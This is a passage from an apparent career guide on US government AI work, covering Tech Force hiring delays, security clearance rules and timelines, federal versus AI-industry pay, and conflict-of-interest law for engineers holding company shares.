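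Officials themselves also point to the agencies' personnel offices. In Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), Kupor described confusion over whether agencies had to give priority to federal employees who lost their jobs in the 2025 cuts. The hiring authority involved did not require it. Agencies also were not used to choosing candidates from a central list.

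At the end of May, the housing department, which had overhauled its hiring process, was only just starting background checks on the people it had selected. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said the delays were not the fault of the Office of Personnel Management and that agency personnel offices had other priorities. Dawn Zimmer, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, said in June that personnel staff there might take a month to complete onboarding.

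Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the programme that sets security standards for the cloud services the government buys, blamed veterans' preference. Waterman complained in July that even the Tech Force had kept civilians out of consideration until every veteran had received an offer. Waterman also said the personnel office had reviewed only veterans' applications for a separate set of FedRAMP cybersecurity jobs, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, rejected the criticism and put Waterman on leave for a time. Its head said veterans make up about 30 per cent of the agency's staff and bring valuable experience.

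Jenny Mattingley, a former federal hiring official now at the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, thinks the problem is partly how agencies apply veterans' preference. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026), she describes a programme that tested everyone's skills first, then gave veterans priority among those who passed. She suspects that the loss of personnel staff in the 2025 cuts has slowed hiring further.

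Waterman's complaint about veterans' preference may well explain why some managers struggled to find the specialists they wanted. But the preference affects whom an agency selects, so it can't explain why some 190 people already selected had not started work by late May. Although some of them had probably received their offers only recently, the longest delays seem to have come after OPM handed over its lists, while agencies chose, vetted and onboarded people. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop in general terms that the programme was hiring on a rolling basis and that "we are going to hit our goal".

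By comparison, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, using direct hire and Schedule A among other tools. The Tech Force put about 500 to work in slightly less time. Central recruitment may have helped, though the two programmes sought somewhat different people. Both are small compared with recent losses. FedScoop reported that by May 2026 the number of federal IT staff had fallen by more than 16,500 since Trump took office, and 500 recruits would replace about 3 per cent of that loss.

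OPM now wants much more hiring to work this way. In guidance dated 30 July 2026, it told agencies to reserve posts and money for technology specialists, including in AI, during the budget year that began in October. At least 60 per cent of outside recruits to the competitive service should come from shared certificates, and at least a third of all outside recruits should be early in their careers. OPM also asked agencies to place new jobs outside Washington where they can.

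The 60 per cent target may be hard to meet. Agencies have often distrusted tests they didn't run and have screened the same candidates two or three times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. The Federation suggests that the agencies' own specialists help design the test so that managers trust the result.

### Planning for delays and cancelled offers

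Since passing OPM's tests does not guarantee a job, it makes sense to apply for several posts at once and to keep applying outside government. Pooled notices are worth applying to because one application can reach many agencies. After an interview, a candidate can ask which hiring authority the agency is using, whether it has the money for the post, and when it will start the background check. The candidate can judge the likely wait better from the answers than from the government-wide average.

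A tentative offer does not yet commit the agency, even if the candidate feels hired, so it is safer to wait for a firm offer with a start date before resigning from another job. Anyone already out of work might reasonably plan on six months without a federal salary, and longer if the post needs a clearance.

A change of policy can also end the process at any point. When he took office on 20 January 2025, Trump barred agencies from filling vacant civilian posts, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Within days the Justice Department withdrew job offers it had made to new lawyers through its honours programme. Trump extended the freeze twice, to mid-October, and separately ordered a plan to limit agencies to one new employee for every four who left.

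Agencies kept hiring under the exceptions, but far less than before. About 122,000 people joined the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, 55 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The IRS had expected to hire roughly 2,200 people to process returns for the 2026 filing season but had hired only 50 by the end of 2025, according to an inspector general's findings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

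A reorganisation can eliminate a whole office. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a unit of technologists who built digital services for other agencies (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). Anyone with an application in progress at such an office would have to start again elsewhere.

New employees serve a probationary period, usually a year, in which they have very limited rights to appeal against dismissal. In February 2025 agencies began dismissing probationary staff in bulk, and Fortune counts thousands of them among the 386,826 people who left the federal workforce over the following year. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the dismissals, but did not order the agencies to take anyone back. Savings therefore matter for someone leaving a secure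 job to work on AI in government, both during the wait to start and during the first year in the post.

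## Security clearances in the United States

Many AI posts in defence, intelligence and the White House require a security clearance, and getting one can easily take longer than the 87 days of an average federal hire. *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the standard for access to classified information across the executive branch. An agency may grant eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and it must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Applicants therefore have to remove the doubt themselves, since the agency does not have to prove that they are a risk.

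The same test applies to "sensitive" posts, whose holders could seriously harm national security even without seeing anything classified. An AI job with no classified work can therefore involve the same investigation.

### What a clearance does not settle

Suitability is a separate judgement about whether a person's character and conduct are good enough for federal employment. Since 30 July 2026, OPM has been able to direct the removal of competitive service staff and career senior executives for misconduct committed after they were hired. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies to keep clearance decisions out of this removal procedure, although one incident, such as an arrest for fraud, can start both a clearance review and a removal case.

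A cleared person also needs a work-related reason to see each piece of classified information, a requirement officials call need-to-know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who looks up an unrelated report out of curiosity has broken the rules and could lose the clearance.

Some classified information, mostly about intelligence sources and methods, is further restricted as "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI). Agencies divide SCI into compartments and admit people to them one by one. Admission can be slow even after a person receives a clearance. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, a contractors' representative complained that problems with SCI nominations had gone unresolved for over a year.

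Intelligence agencies often require a polygraph as well. Under the directive, an agency may not reject someone because of the examiner's technical reading of the charts unless other significant information supports that reading. But refusing a required test will normally end the application, and anything the applicant admits during the test counts toward the decision, probably more than the charts do.

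### The levels and who can hold them

The levels depend on how much harm a leak would likely do. The right-hand column follows *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

| Level | Likely harm from a leak | Background investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Moderate tier |
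| Secret | Serious damage | Moderate tier |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | High tier |
| Top Secret with SCI access | Exceptionally grave damage | High tier, plus admission to each compartment |

The Department of Energy has its own names for clearances that give access to nuclear secrets. An L clearance requires a moderate-tier background investigation, and a Q clearance requires a high-tier one. These clearances matter to AI staff at the national laboratories.

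Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, lets an agency give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access for a specific programme, but this is uncommon. Contractors, consultants and grant recipients can hold clearances on the same terms as officials. Members of Congress and federal judges don't go through the clearance process, and the president decides how far it applies to White House staff.

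### From sponsorship to appeal

Individuals can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application for a particular job, according to *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide from USFCR, a firm that sells services to contractors. AI researchers therefore can't get cleared before looking for a post, though they can avoid creating problems for a later application.

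The applicant then completes a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, drug use and debts. A simpler form is being introduced. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the first few hundred people used it between April and June, but only to update existing files. The council also reports that investigators sent back 2.9 per cent of cases in that quarter because of missing fingerprints and similar errors, which took an average of 12.5 days per case to fix.

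The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. About two dozen other agencies also conduct them, including several intelligence agencies that vet their own staff. Investigators check records and, for higher-level clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them.

An adjudicator then decides the case. The directive's thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, considering such things as how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and whether it is likely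 to happen again. One serious problem can be enough to refuse a clearance. An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

Many people start work before the final vetting decision, because an agency can make a preliminary determination from the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. At the agencies that report it, this took about 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk posts in the latest quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people in vetting do not have to wait for a final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. The estimate also includes many people who do not need a clearance.

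A preliminary determination lets someone start work, but they need at least an interim clearance to see classified material. An interim clearance gives temporary access while the investigation continues. The Institute for Law & AI found that interim clearances can save months but that agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because agencies overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. It also notes that some political appointees have received clearances within days, while ordinary recruits wait two to six months or more. Applicants can reasonably ask whether an office grants interim clearances and what work they could do without one.

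After approval, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the post. This "continuous vetting" has replaced reinvestigations every few years, and DCSA stopped taking requests for those, with few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. DCSA's backlog of alerts needing investigation grew from 9,000 in April to 27,000 in June. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, told NISPPAC that it reviewed more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter in an average of 13 days, according to ExecutiveGov.

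An agency that intends to refuse or revoke a clearance normally sends a statement of reasons, which the person can answer in writing. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) also lets contractors' staff ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). An appeal board can then review the judge's decision. Federal employees usually appeal within their own agency.

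The courts offer limited recourse to people who are refused a clearance or lose one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that no one has a right to a clearance and held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the reasons for refusing one. This considerably weakens the job protections of career officials. If an official's post requires a clearance and the agency revokes it, the agency can dismiss the official for lacking one. The board can then examine only whether the agency followed the procedure and whether the post actually required a clearance. Courts have left some room for constitutional claims.

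### How long it takes

| People and stage | Period | Cases in the average | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, start to finish | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90 per cent | 85 days | 148 days |
| All agencies, start to finish | April to June 2026, projected | Fastest 90 per cent | 82 days | 146 days |
| Defence contractors, start to finish | Presented in September 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
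| DCSA, investigation only | April to June 2026 | All | 57 days | 82 days |

The government-wide figures come from the council, which classes Secret as moderate risk and Top Secret as high risk. Its targets are 40 days for Secret and 75 days for Top Secret. The figures cover the time from when the agency begins collecting the applicant's information to when it records the decision, so they don't include any wait for SCI access.

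The contractor figures come from DCSA officials, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. Adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes more than half the total time, at 117 days for Secret and 126 for Top Secret. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave total times of 156 and 227 days for the last quarter of 2025, but DCSA calculated those from the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so part of the apparent increase comes from the change in method.

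For many AI researchers, the averages that include every case are the better guide. The older averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and people with foreign relatives, several nationalities or business abroad are more likely to be in that tenth because they take longer to investigate.

There is some reason to doubt all these figures. The GAO checked a sample of official timeliness statistics for 2024 and found 86 per cent of them inaccurate, mostly because of a calculation method that violated the government's own guidance. Much of what officials told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Agencies say they have corrected the method, but one of the council's two reports for the same quarter of 2026 gives 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations and the other gives 60.

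### The guidelines applied to AI researchers

Foreign ties are probably the most common complication, because so many people in the field were born abroad or work with people who were. A foreign spouse does not disqualify an applicant, but adjudicators look for a "heightened risk" that another government could use the relationship to apply pressure or persuasion. The country matters a great deal: a Canadian spouse with a job in Boston raises little concern, while a spouse whose parents work for a Chinese ministry raises much more because China is known for collecting American secrets. Applicants can address this concern by showing that they have deep, long-standing ties to the United States or that their relatives' positions make a conflict of loyalty unlikely.

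The same guideline covers foreign co-authors, because it applies to professional associates as well as family. Casual and infrequent contact is mitigating, so a paper written with a distant group over email should be easy to explain. A ten-year collaboration with a friend at a university that does military research is harder to explain. Concealing a contact is worse than having one, so researchers who may want a clearance would benefit from keeping a record of their close foreign colleagues and foreign travel.

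Adjudicators would assess a job at a foreign-funded laboratory against several guidelines. The outside activities guideline covers paid or voluntary work for a foreign government, organisation or national, and the foreign preference guideline covers a post in a foreign government. The outside activities guideline is mainly a problem for people who want to keep the outside work while they hold a clearance. They can mitigate the concern by leaving that work once a security office identifies a conflict, or by getting the office to confirm that there isn't one. Neither guideline mentions an American company that has merely accepted foreign investment. In that case, the applicant's own contacts with the investor would matter more. The outside activities guideline also covers work for American organisations that publish on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology, including many AI policy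 think tanks.

By law, no agency may clear a current unlawful user of a controlled substance, and no official can waive the ban. This applies to cannabis users even in states that have legalised it. *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that continued use is still disqualifying despite the partial federal rescheduling of marijuana in 2026. Smoking cannabis in a country where it is legal can also count against an applicant under the guideline on personal conduct.

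Past drug use is easier to excuse than current use. In a 2026 case, a DOHA judge described earlier recreational use as "relevant, but not determinative". Time, a record of abstinence and a signed promise to stay away from drugs all help, and the promise must accept that any relapse is grounds for revocation. In March 2026, another DOHA judge refused a clearance to an applicant who had no lawyer and had not overcome the concern about drugs (Borgstrom, 2026). The decision came seven months after the statement of reasons. A second applicant filed forms in November 2022 and October 2023, did not receive a statement of reasons about drugs until May 2025, and was also refused a clearance, according to the DOHA decision. DOHA's published rulings are useful, but they concern contractors, and agencies seldom publish decisions about their own employees.

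The financial concerns in the guidelines are unpaid debts, unfiled or false tax returns, gambling, and wealth with no visible legal source. The guidelines don't mention cryptocurrency. Someone who made a fortune on tokens or on shares in an AI company can resolve concerns about unexplained wealth with purchase records and tax returns, but undeclared gains are a real problem. Substantial holdings in foreign companies can also raise concerns about foreign influence, although small or routine investments usually don't.

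Lawful protest is not a listed concern. The allegiance guideline covers force, violence and other illegal means, including "association or sympathy" with groups that use illegal means to influence the government. A researcher who joined a permitted march for a pause in AI development should have nothing to explain under it. If the group also blocked the entrance to a federal building, an adjudicator could ask what the researcher knew and when they left. An arrest counts as possible criminal conduct even without a charge, though it matters less over time. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* includes a separate directive on collecting public social media posts, so applicants can expect that someone may read theirs.

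Dual nationality alone does not disqualify an applicant, and neither does using the ordinary rights that come with it. Applicants can run into problems if they hide a foreign passport, enter the United States on it, or act in ways that favour the other country. Foreign citizenship acquired through birth or parents is easier to explain than citizenship sought recently, and willingness to renounce it counts in the applicant's favour. Before 2017, many agencies treated simply having a foreign passport as a problem. Holders may now keep and use one within limits, as ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) reported.

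Some further concerns apply especially to people from AI companies. "Protected information" includes an employer's proprietary information, so leaking internal documents to a journalist could count against an applicant even if the motive was safety. Breaking a written promise made as a condition of employment could also count against them. Security researchers who have broken into a system without permission will have to explain it, but authorised testing of a model's defences should cause no difficulty.

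Lying on the clearance form is much riskier than most of what people lie about. A deliberate omission is a concern in itself, and it turns a forgivable fact into evidence of dishonesty. Correcting the omission promptly, before an investigator raises it, mitigates the concern. Seeing a therapist can't by itself count against applicants, though some are tempted to hide it. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, called the contrary belief a "pervasive myth".

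### What a clearance does to a career

The main benefit of a clearance is access to posts that are otherwise closed. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* mentions posts in the intelligence agencies and the defence department, and certain other national security posts. A clearance also speeds up later moves. Within the defence department, accepting someone whom another office has already vetted takes about two days, compared with months for a newcomer. But unresolved vetting alerts can block such a move, and contractors complain that DCSA has set no deadline for resolving them. People who leave government for more than five years have to go through initial vetting again, which matters to anyone planning to alternate between government and industry.

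Evidence that a clearance raises pay is weak. A clearance does not change the salary of a federal post, which depends on the grade. Any premium would come from contractors, who save months by hiring someone already cleared. The usual figures come from recruiters such as ClearanceJobs, which surveys its own users and earns money from recruiting cleared staff. Cleared workers also tend to have particular occupations and live in expensive places, so a simple comparison of salaries is a poor measure of how much the clearance itself adds.

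Denial rates are also hard to establish. The council's quarterly reports include counts of days, cases and alerts but not refusals, and DOHA's published decisions cover only people who contested a refusal. A true rate would also need to include applicants who withdrew because they expected a refusal.

Clearance holders must report private foreign travel, usually in advance, and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. These requirements are a modest burden for an official with a settled domestic life, but a heavier one for a researcher who attends conferences abroad and shares an apartment with a foreign colleague.

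Everyone with access to classified information promises never to disclose it. People given access to SCI also agree that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit any writing that might draw on it for government review before showing it to anyone without clearance. The government agrees to respond within 30 working days, which is a long time in AI research. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of obligation in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), when it let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

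For a researcher, the lack of a public record may be a bigger drawback than the review. Someone who spends two years evaluating foreign models in a classified setting might have no papers or code to show a later employer, who would see only a job title and a general description. Former colleagues can vouch for the quality of the work but not describe it. This matters much more for someone just out of a doctorate than for someone who already has a reputation.

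### Political withdrawals since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials, NBC Connecticut reported. They had signed a letter during the 2020 campaign suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In the order, Trump accused them of using the intelligence agencies' standing to influence the election. He also revoked the clearance of John Bolton, a former national security adviser, saying that Bolton's memoir contained sensitive information.

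In March, Trump's (2025) *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information* ended access for fifteen named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the lawyer Mark Zaid, and for the rest of Biden's family. The stated reason, that access was "no longer in the national interest", is not one of the thirteen guidelines. Critics saw this as retaliation. In 2021, Biden had cut off Trump's access to intelligence, citing Trump's "erratic behavior" (WBHM, *Trump revokes classified access for Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and others*).

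Most of these people had already left government and lost little in practice, but others still needed their clearances for work, including Zaid, who represents clients in national security cases. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's civilian cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and had rejected claims that the vote was rigged. The order accused Krebs of abusing that office to censor speech. It also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, although they were not involved in the dispute.

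In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising intelligence or mishandling secrets. She published no evidence about individual officials. The 37 included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI.

Several million people are in the vetting system, and these cases involve a tiny fraction of them, mostly people connected to a political dispute. An AI specialist in a technical job probably faces little risk of this kind. But losing a clearance is severe for a serving official, who can hardly do classified work without one and, after *Egan*, has few ways to challenge the reasons for the loss.

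## Pay, shareholdings and the rules on moving to and from industry

In February 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, advertised for someone to evaluate the most advanced AI models at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). In November Anthropic advertised for a gas specialist at $405,000 a year, according to The National's *Anthropic posts $405,000-a-year job for gas specialist to secure fuel for AI* (2026). For AI researchers, though, shares usually matter more than salary, and they also cause most of the legal difficulty when someone moves from a company into government.

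### How the government sets pay

Most professional staff are on the General Schedule (GS), which has fifteen grades of ten steps each. The grade depends on the job, and the step mainly on time served. New employees normally start at step 1, but an agency can offer a higher step to someone with unusually good qualifications. A locality supplement raises pay in expensive areas. In 2026 it is 33.94 per cent in Washington, and 46.34 per cent around San Francisco, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026). The Washington figures below come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) and include the supplement.

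| Grade | Step 1 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-12 | $102,415 | $133,142 |
| GS-13 | $121,785 | $158,322 |
| GS-14 | $143,913 | $187,093 |
| GS-15 | $169,279 | $197,200 (capped) |

By law, GS salaries can't exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate pay scale for the most senior political posts. Without this cap, a GS-15 official at step 10 would earn about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco. GS-15 staff reach the cap at step 6 in Washington and step 3 in San Francisco. CAISI has an office in each city, and the cap means its most senior engineers get little benefit from San Francisco's larger locality supplement.

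Federal pay rose by only 1 per cent in 2026. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal staff, forecasts no general rise in 2027, though OPM has not yet issued the official pay tables. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions a continuing pay freeze for certain senior political officials, so some appointees may earn less than the official rate for their post.

Agencies can pay more in a few ways. OPM can approve special salary rates for occupations that are hard to fill, but the level IV cap applies to these too. An agency can also repay student loans or offer a recruitment bonus in return for a promise to stay. Staff bonuses are limited to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump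 administration. Bonuses and awards do not count towards the level IV cap, but total pay has a separate limit, which was $250,600 in 2025. An engineer on the maximum salary with a 25 per cent bonus would earn $246,500.

NIST has its own pay system, which also covers CAISI's staff. It replaces the General Schedule's fifteen grades with five broad bands and ties rises to performance rather than time served. In 2026, scientists and engineers in Washington earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV (equivalent to GS-13 and GS-14) and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V (equivalent to GS-15), according to NIST (2026). The February job notice covered both bands. NIST can therefore offer a strong 28-year-old a salary that would take many years to reach on the General Schedule, but its maximum salary is no higher.

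The notice, on a NIST page, allowed direct hire and described an appointment that might last up to four years. By 30 September 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, according to its NIST careers page.

### What AI companies pay

An older Anthropic advertisement for a safety research post listed a salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata, for a residency of up to six months that requires no machine learning background. People in policy can earn similar amounts. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers experts in fields such as law, policy and philosophy $100,000 to $167,000 for four months' work. Even the lower figure is close to what a GS-12 policy analyst in Washington earns in a year.

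These salaries are usually the smaller part of the package. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news site, divides the total into about £87 million in wages and £168 million in share awards, nearly twice as much (2026, *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励*). Anthropic's average cost per employee is lower, at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year, a figure taken from the company's updated prospectus (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

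These averages are an imperfect guide to individual pay. A few very large packages can raise them a lot, and the cost a company records for a share award can differ greatly from what the employee eventually gets for the shares. But *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion in shares.

### The cost of two years in government

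The financial cost of a two-year stint is twice the yearly pay gap, plus any equity the person loses, minus any later increase in earnings that the experience brings. A hypothetical engineer who earns $340,000 a year at an AI company and would earn the maximum of $197,200 at CAISI would give up $142,800 a year in salary, or $285,600 over two years.

If the engineer's whole package matches the Anthropic average of $1.28 million, and everything above the salary is shares, the engineer also gives up about $943,000 of shares in each year away. The table excludes tax, and its share prices are those at the time the engineer could have sold.

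| Shares forgone over two years | Salary lost | Value of shares lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or shares that turn out worthless | $0.29 million | $0 | $0.29 million |
| Average awards, price falls by half | $0.29 million | $0.94 million | $1.23 million |
| Average awards, price unchanged | $0.29 million | $1.89 million | $2.17 million |
| Average awards, price doubles | $0.29 million | $3.77 million | $4.06 million |

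If government experience later raised the engineer's pay by $50,000 a year for five years, the $250,000 gain would almost cancel the salary loss in the first row but make little difference to the other rows. The $50,000 is only an illustration, as there seems to be no good evidence on how much a government AI post adds to later pay.

The first row describes many people. Most academics, non-profit staff and engineers at ordinary software companies have no valuable shares to lose, and many earn much less than $340,000. For a university researcher on $130,000, a job at CAISSI could mean a pay rise.

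Someone who forfeits $1 million of unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over, loses $1 million, while someone who sells $1 million of vested shares receives that amount in cash. The seller misses any later rise in the price but also avoids any fall. Anthropic's shares had slipped below their initial offering price by 24 November 2026, according to The National, so an employee who could have sold at the offering price on joining the government would have been better off selling than keeping them.

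### The conflict-of-interest rules, applied to an engineer

Suppose an engineer leaves a listed AI company for CAISSI with $500,000 of vested shares and $2 million that will vest over the next three years. CAISSI wants the engineer to test the company's next model.

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids this. It bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific parties or on a narrow, identifiable group, so the test of a single company's model would qualify, but general advice on measuring AI across the whole economy probably would not. Prosecutors do not need to show that the official acted dishonestly. Some small holdings are exempt, such as up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company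 involved in the matter, but the engineer's holdings are far too large to qualify.

The engineer must disclose the shares in a confidential financial report, Form OGE-450, which the NIST notice requires within 30 days of starting work and every year after that. More senior officials file a public report. The ban on conflicts of interest applies from the first day, before the form is due, so talking to the agency's ethics office before accepting the job is much safer.

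The simplest remedy is recusal, or staying out of the matter. This works well for an official who deals with the company once a year, but badly at a small centre that mainly tests models from a handful of companies. The engineer might also have to stay out of some work on competitors if the results would predictably affect the value of the shares. Even officials with no shares should normally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

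Another remedy is divestment, or selling the shares. If the engineer bought the vested shares years ago for almost nothing, selling them could mean a capital gains tax bill of around $100,000. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that defers this tax if the engineer gets the certificate before selling and moves the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The engineer then owes the tax when selling those investments.

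None of this helps with the $2 million of unvested shares, because the engineer can't sell shares the company hasn't handed over. The company could let them keep vesting, but section 209 of the criminal code forbids it to pay an official for government work, so the shares must be a reward for past work at the company. They would also remain a conflict of interest under section 208. If the company instead hands over the shares early as a special favour, knowing that the engineer is joining the government, the engineer will normally have to stay out of government matters involving the company for two years.

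The US Tech Force, the government's two-year programme for technologists, shows how unsettled this is in practice. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the programme, according to its website, "expects" recruits to be able to keep such packages, but employers have to review the details case by case, and agency ethics offices may need to do so again whenever a recruit's work changes. People nominated by partner companies can take unpaid leave from those companies to join. This protects their jobs but creates another conflict of interest, because section 208 treats the financial interests of an official's future employer as the official's own. An engineer with a guaranteed job to return to would have to stay out of matters affecting the company even after selling all their shares in it.

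Salvador and colleagues say that AI experts hesitate to join the government because they would have to divest most of their equity in technology companies. This overstates what the law requires. An engineer who works on the Treasury's payment systems, for example, may be able to keep AI shares and stay out of a few decisions. The claim is closer to the truth for people who work at CAISSI.

### A White House adviser with a waiver

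An official's superiors can also waive the ban under section 208, but only if they decide, in writing and in advance, that the official's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while staying at the investment firm Craft Ventures. According to a White House memorandum of March 2025, Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. The White House gave him a waiver to work on cryptocurrency policy despite his remaining holdings, and later another for AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, 449 with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account of a conflict of interest.

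The sales were real and large, and an adviser who knows the industry will nearly always have money in it. A waiver is also better than a secret conflict, because outsiders can usually obtain the document and criticise it. But officials consider, among other factors, how large the holding is relative to the person's other assets. A $2 million stake would be most of the hypothetical engineer's wealth but a trivial share of a rich investor's. The investor therefore has a better case for a waiver, even though a White House adviser can affect AI companies' value far more than a test engineer can. This test is reasonable if the worry is temptation, but it does much less to reassure people who worry that investors' general outlook will shape policy, since selling a few holdings would not change that outlook.

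### Going back to industry

The rules on leaving mostly restrict contact with the government and rarely stop anyone taking a job. Under section 207, former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials must also wait a year before trying to influence their old agency on any subject on behalf of a new employer, and the most senior must wait two. Most engineers fall below the pay threshold for the rule on senior officials.

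The engineer could therefore leave CAISSI and start work the next day at a company whose model they had tested. They could not argue with CAISSI about that test on the company's behalf, but could generally advise colleagues behind the scenes on how to do so, as long as the advice contained no confidential information. The engineer must not keep testing the company's models while discussing a job with it, because section 208 applies as soon as negotiations begin.

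### Experiments on pay and recruitment

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, tested the common argument that higher pay would attract recruits to public service who care more about money than about the work. Mexico's government was hiring development workers for some of its poorest towns, and the economists randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month.

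The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and had earned more in previous jobs. They scored no worse on measures of public service motivation. The higher wage also raised the share of people who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 43 per cent, and helped to fill posts in distant and violent towns. The experiment did not measure how well the people hired later did the job.

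In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee tracked recruits to a new community health worker post in Zambia after they started work. The recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in half of 48 districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the other half. Actual pay and prospects were the same everywhere.

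The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but these tended to be weaker candidates whom the selection panels turned down. The people hired through the career posters were more able and about equally public-spirited. They made 29 per cent more home visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas was about 25 per cent lower.

Both experiments are evidence against the idea that paying more, or advertising better prospects, drives out motivation. The Zambian result depends on selectors being able to recognise good candidates, which federal agencies have sometimes struggled to do. Neither experiment tested a pay gap close to the one in AI. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, whereas the average cost of an Anthropic employee is more than six times the federal maximum. The studies are a better guide to how a rise of $50,000 would affect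 a doctoral student choosing between CAISSI and a university than to how it would affect a senior researcher at OpenAI.

### Proposals to pay AI specialists more

Salvador and colleagues propose that, for some AI roles, OPM use "critical position pay", an existing power to exceed the normal pay limits for a few vital posts. They also want Congress to create a category of "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modelled on a Pentagon scheme. An agency could then hire up to 20 of these specialists outside the usual hiring rules and pay ranges. Their "Tech Force Reserve" would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies.

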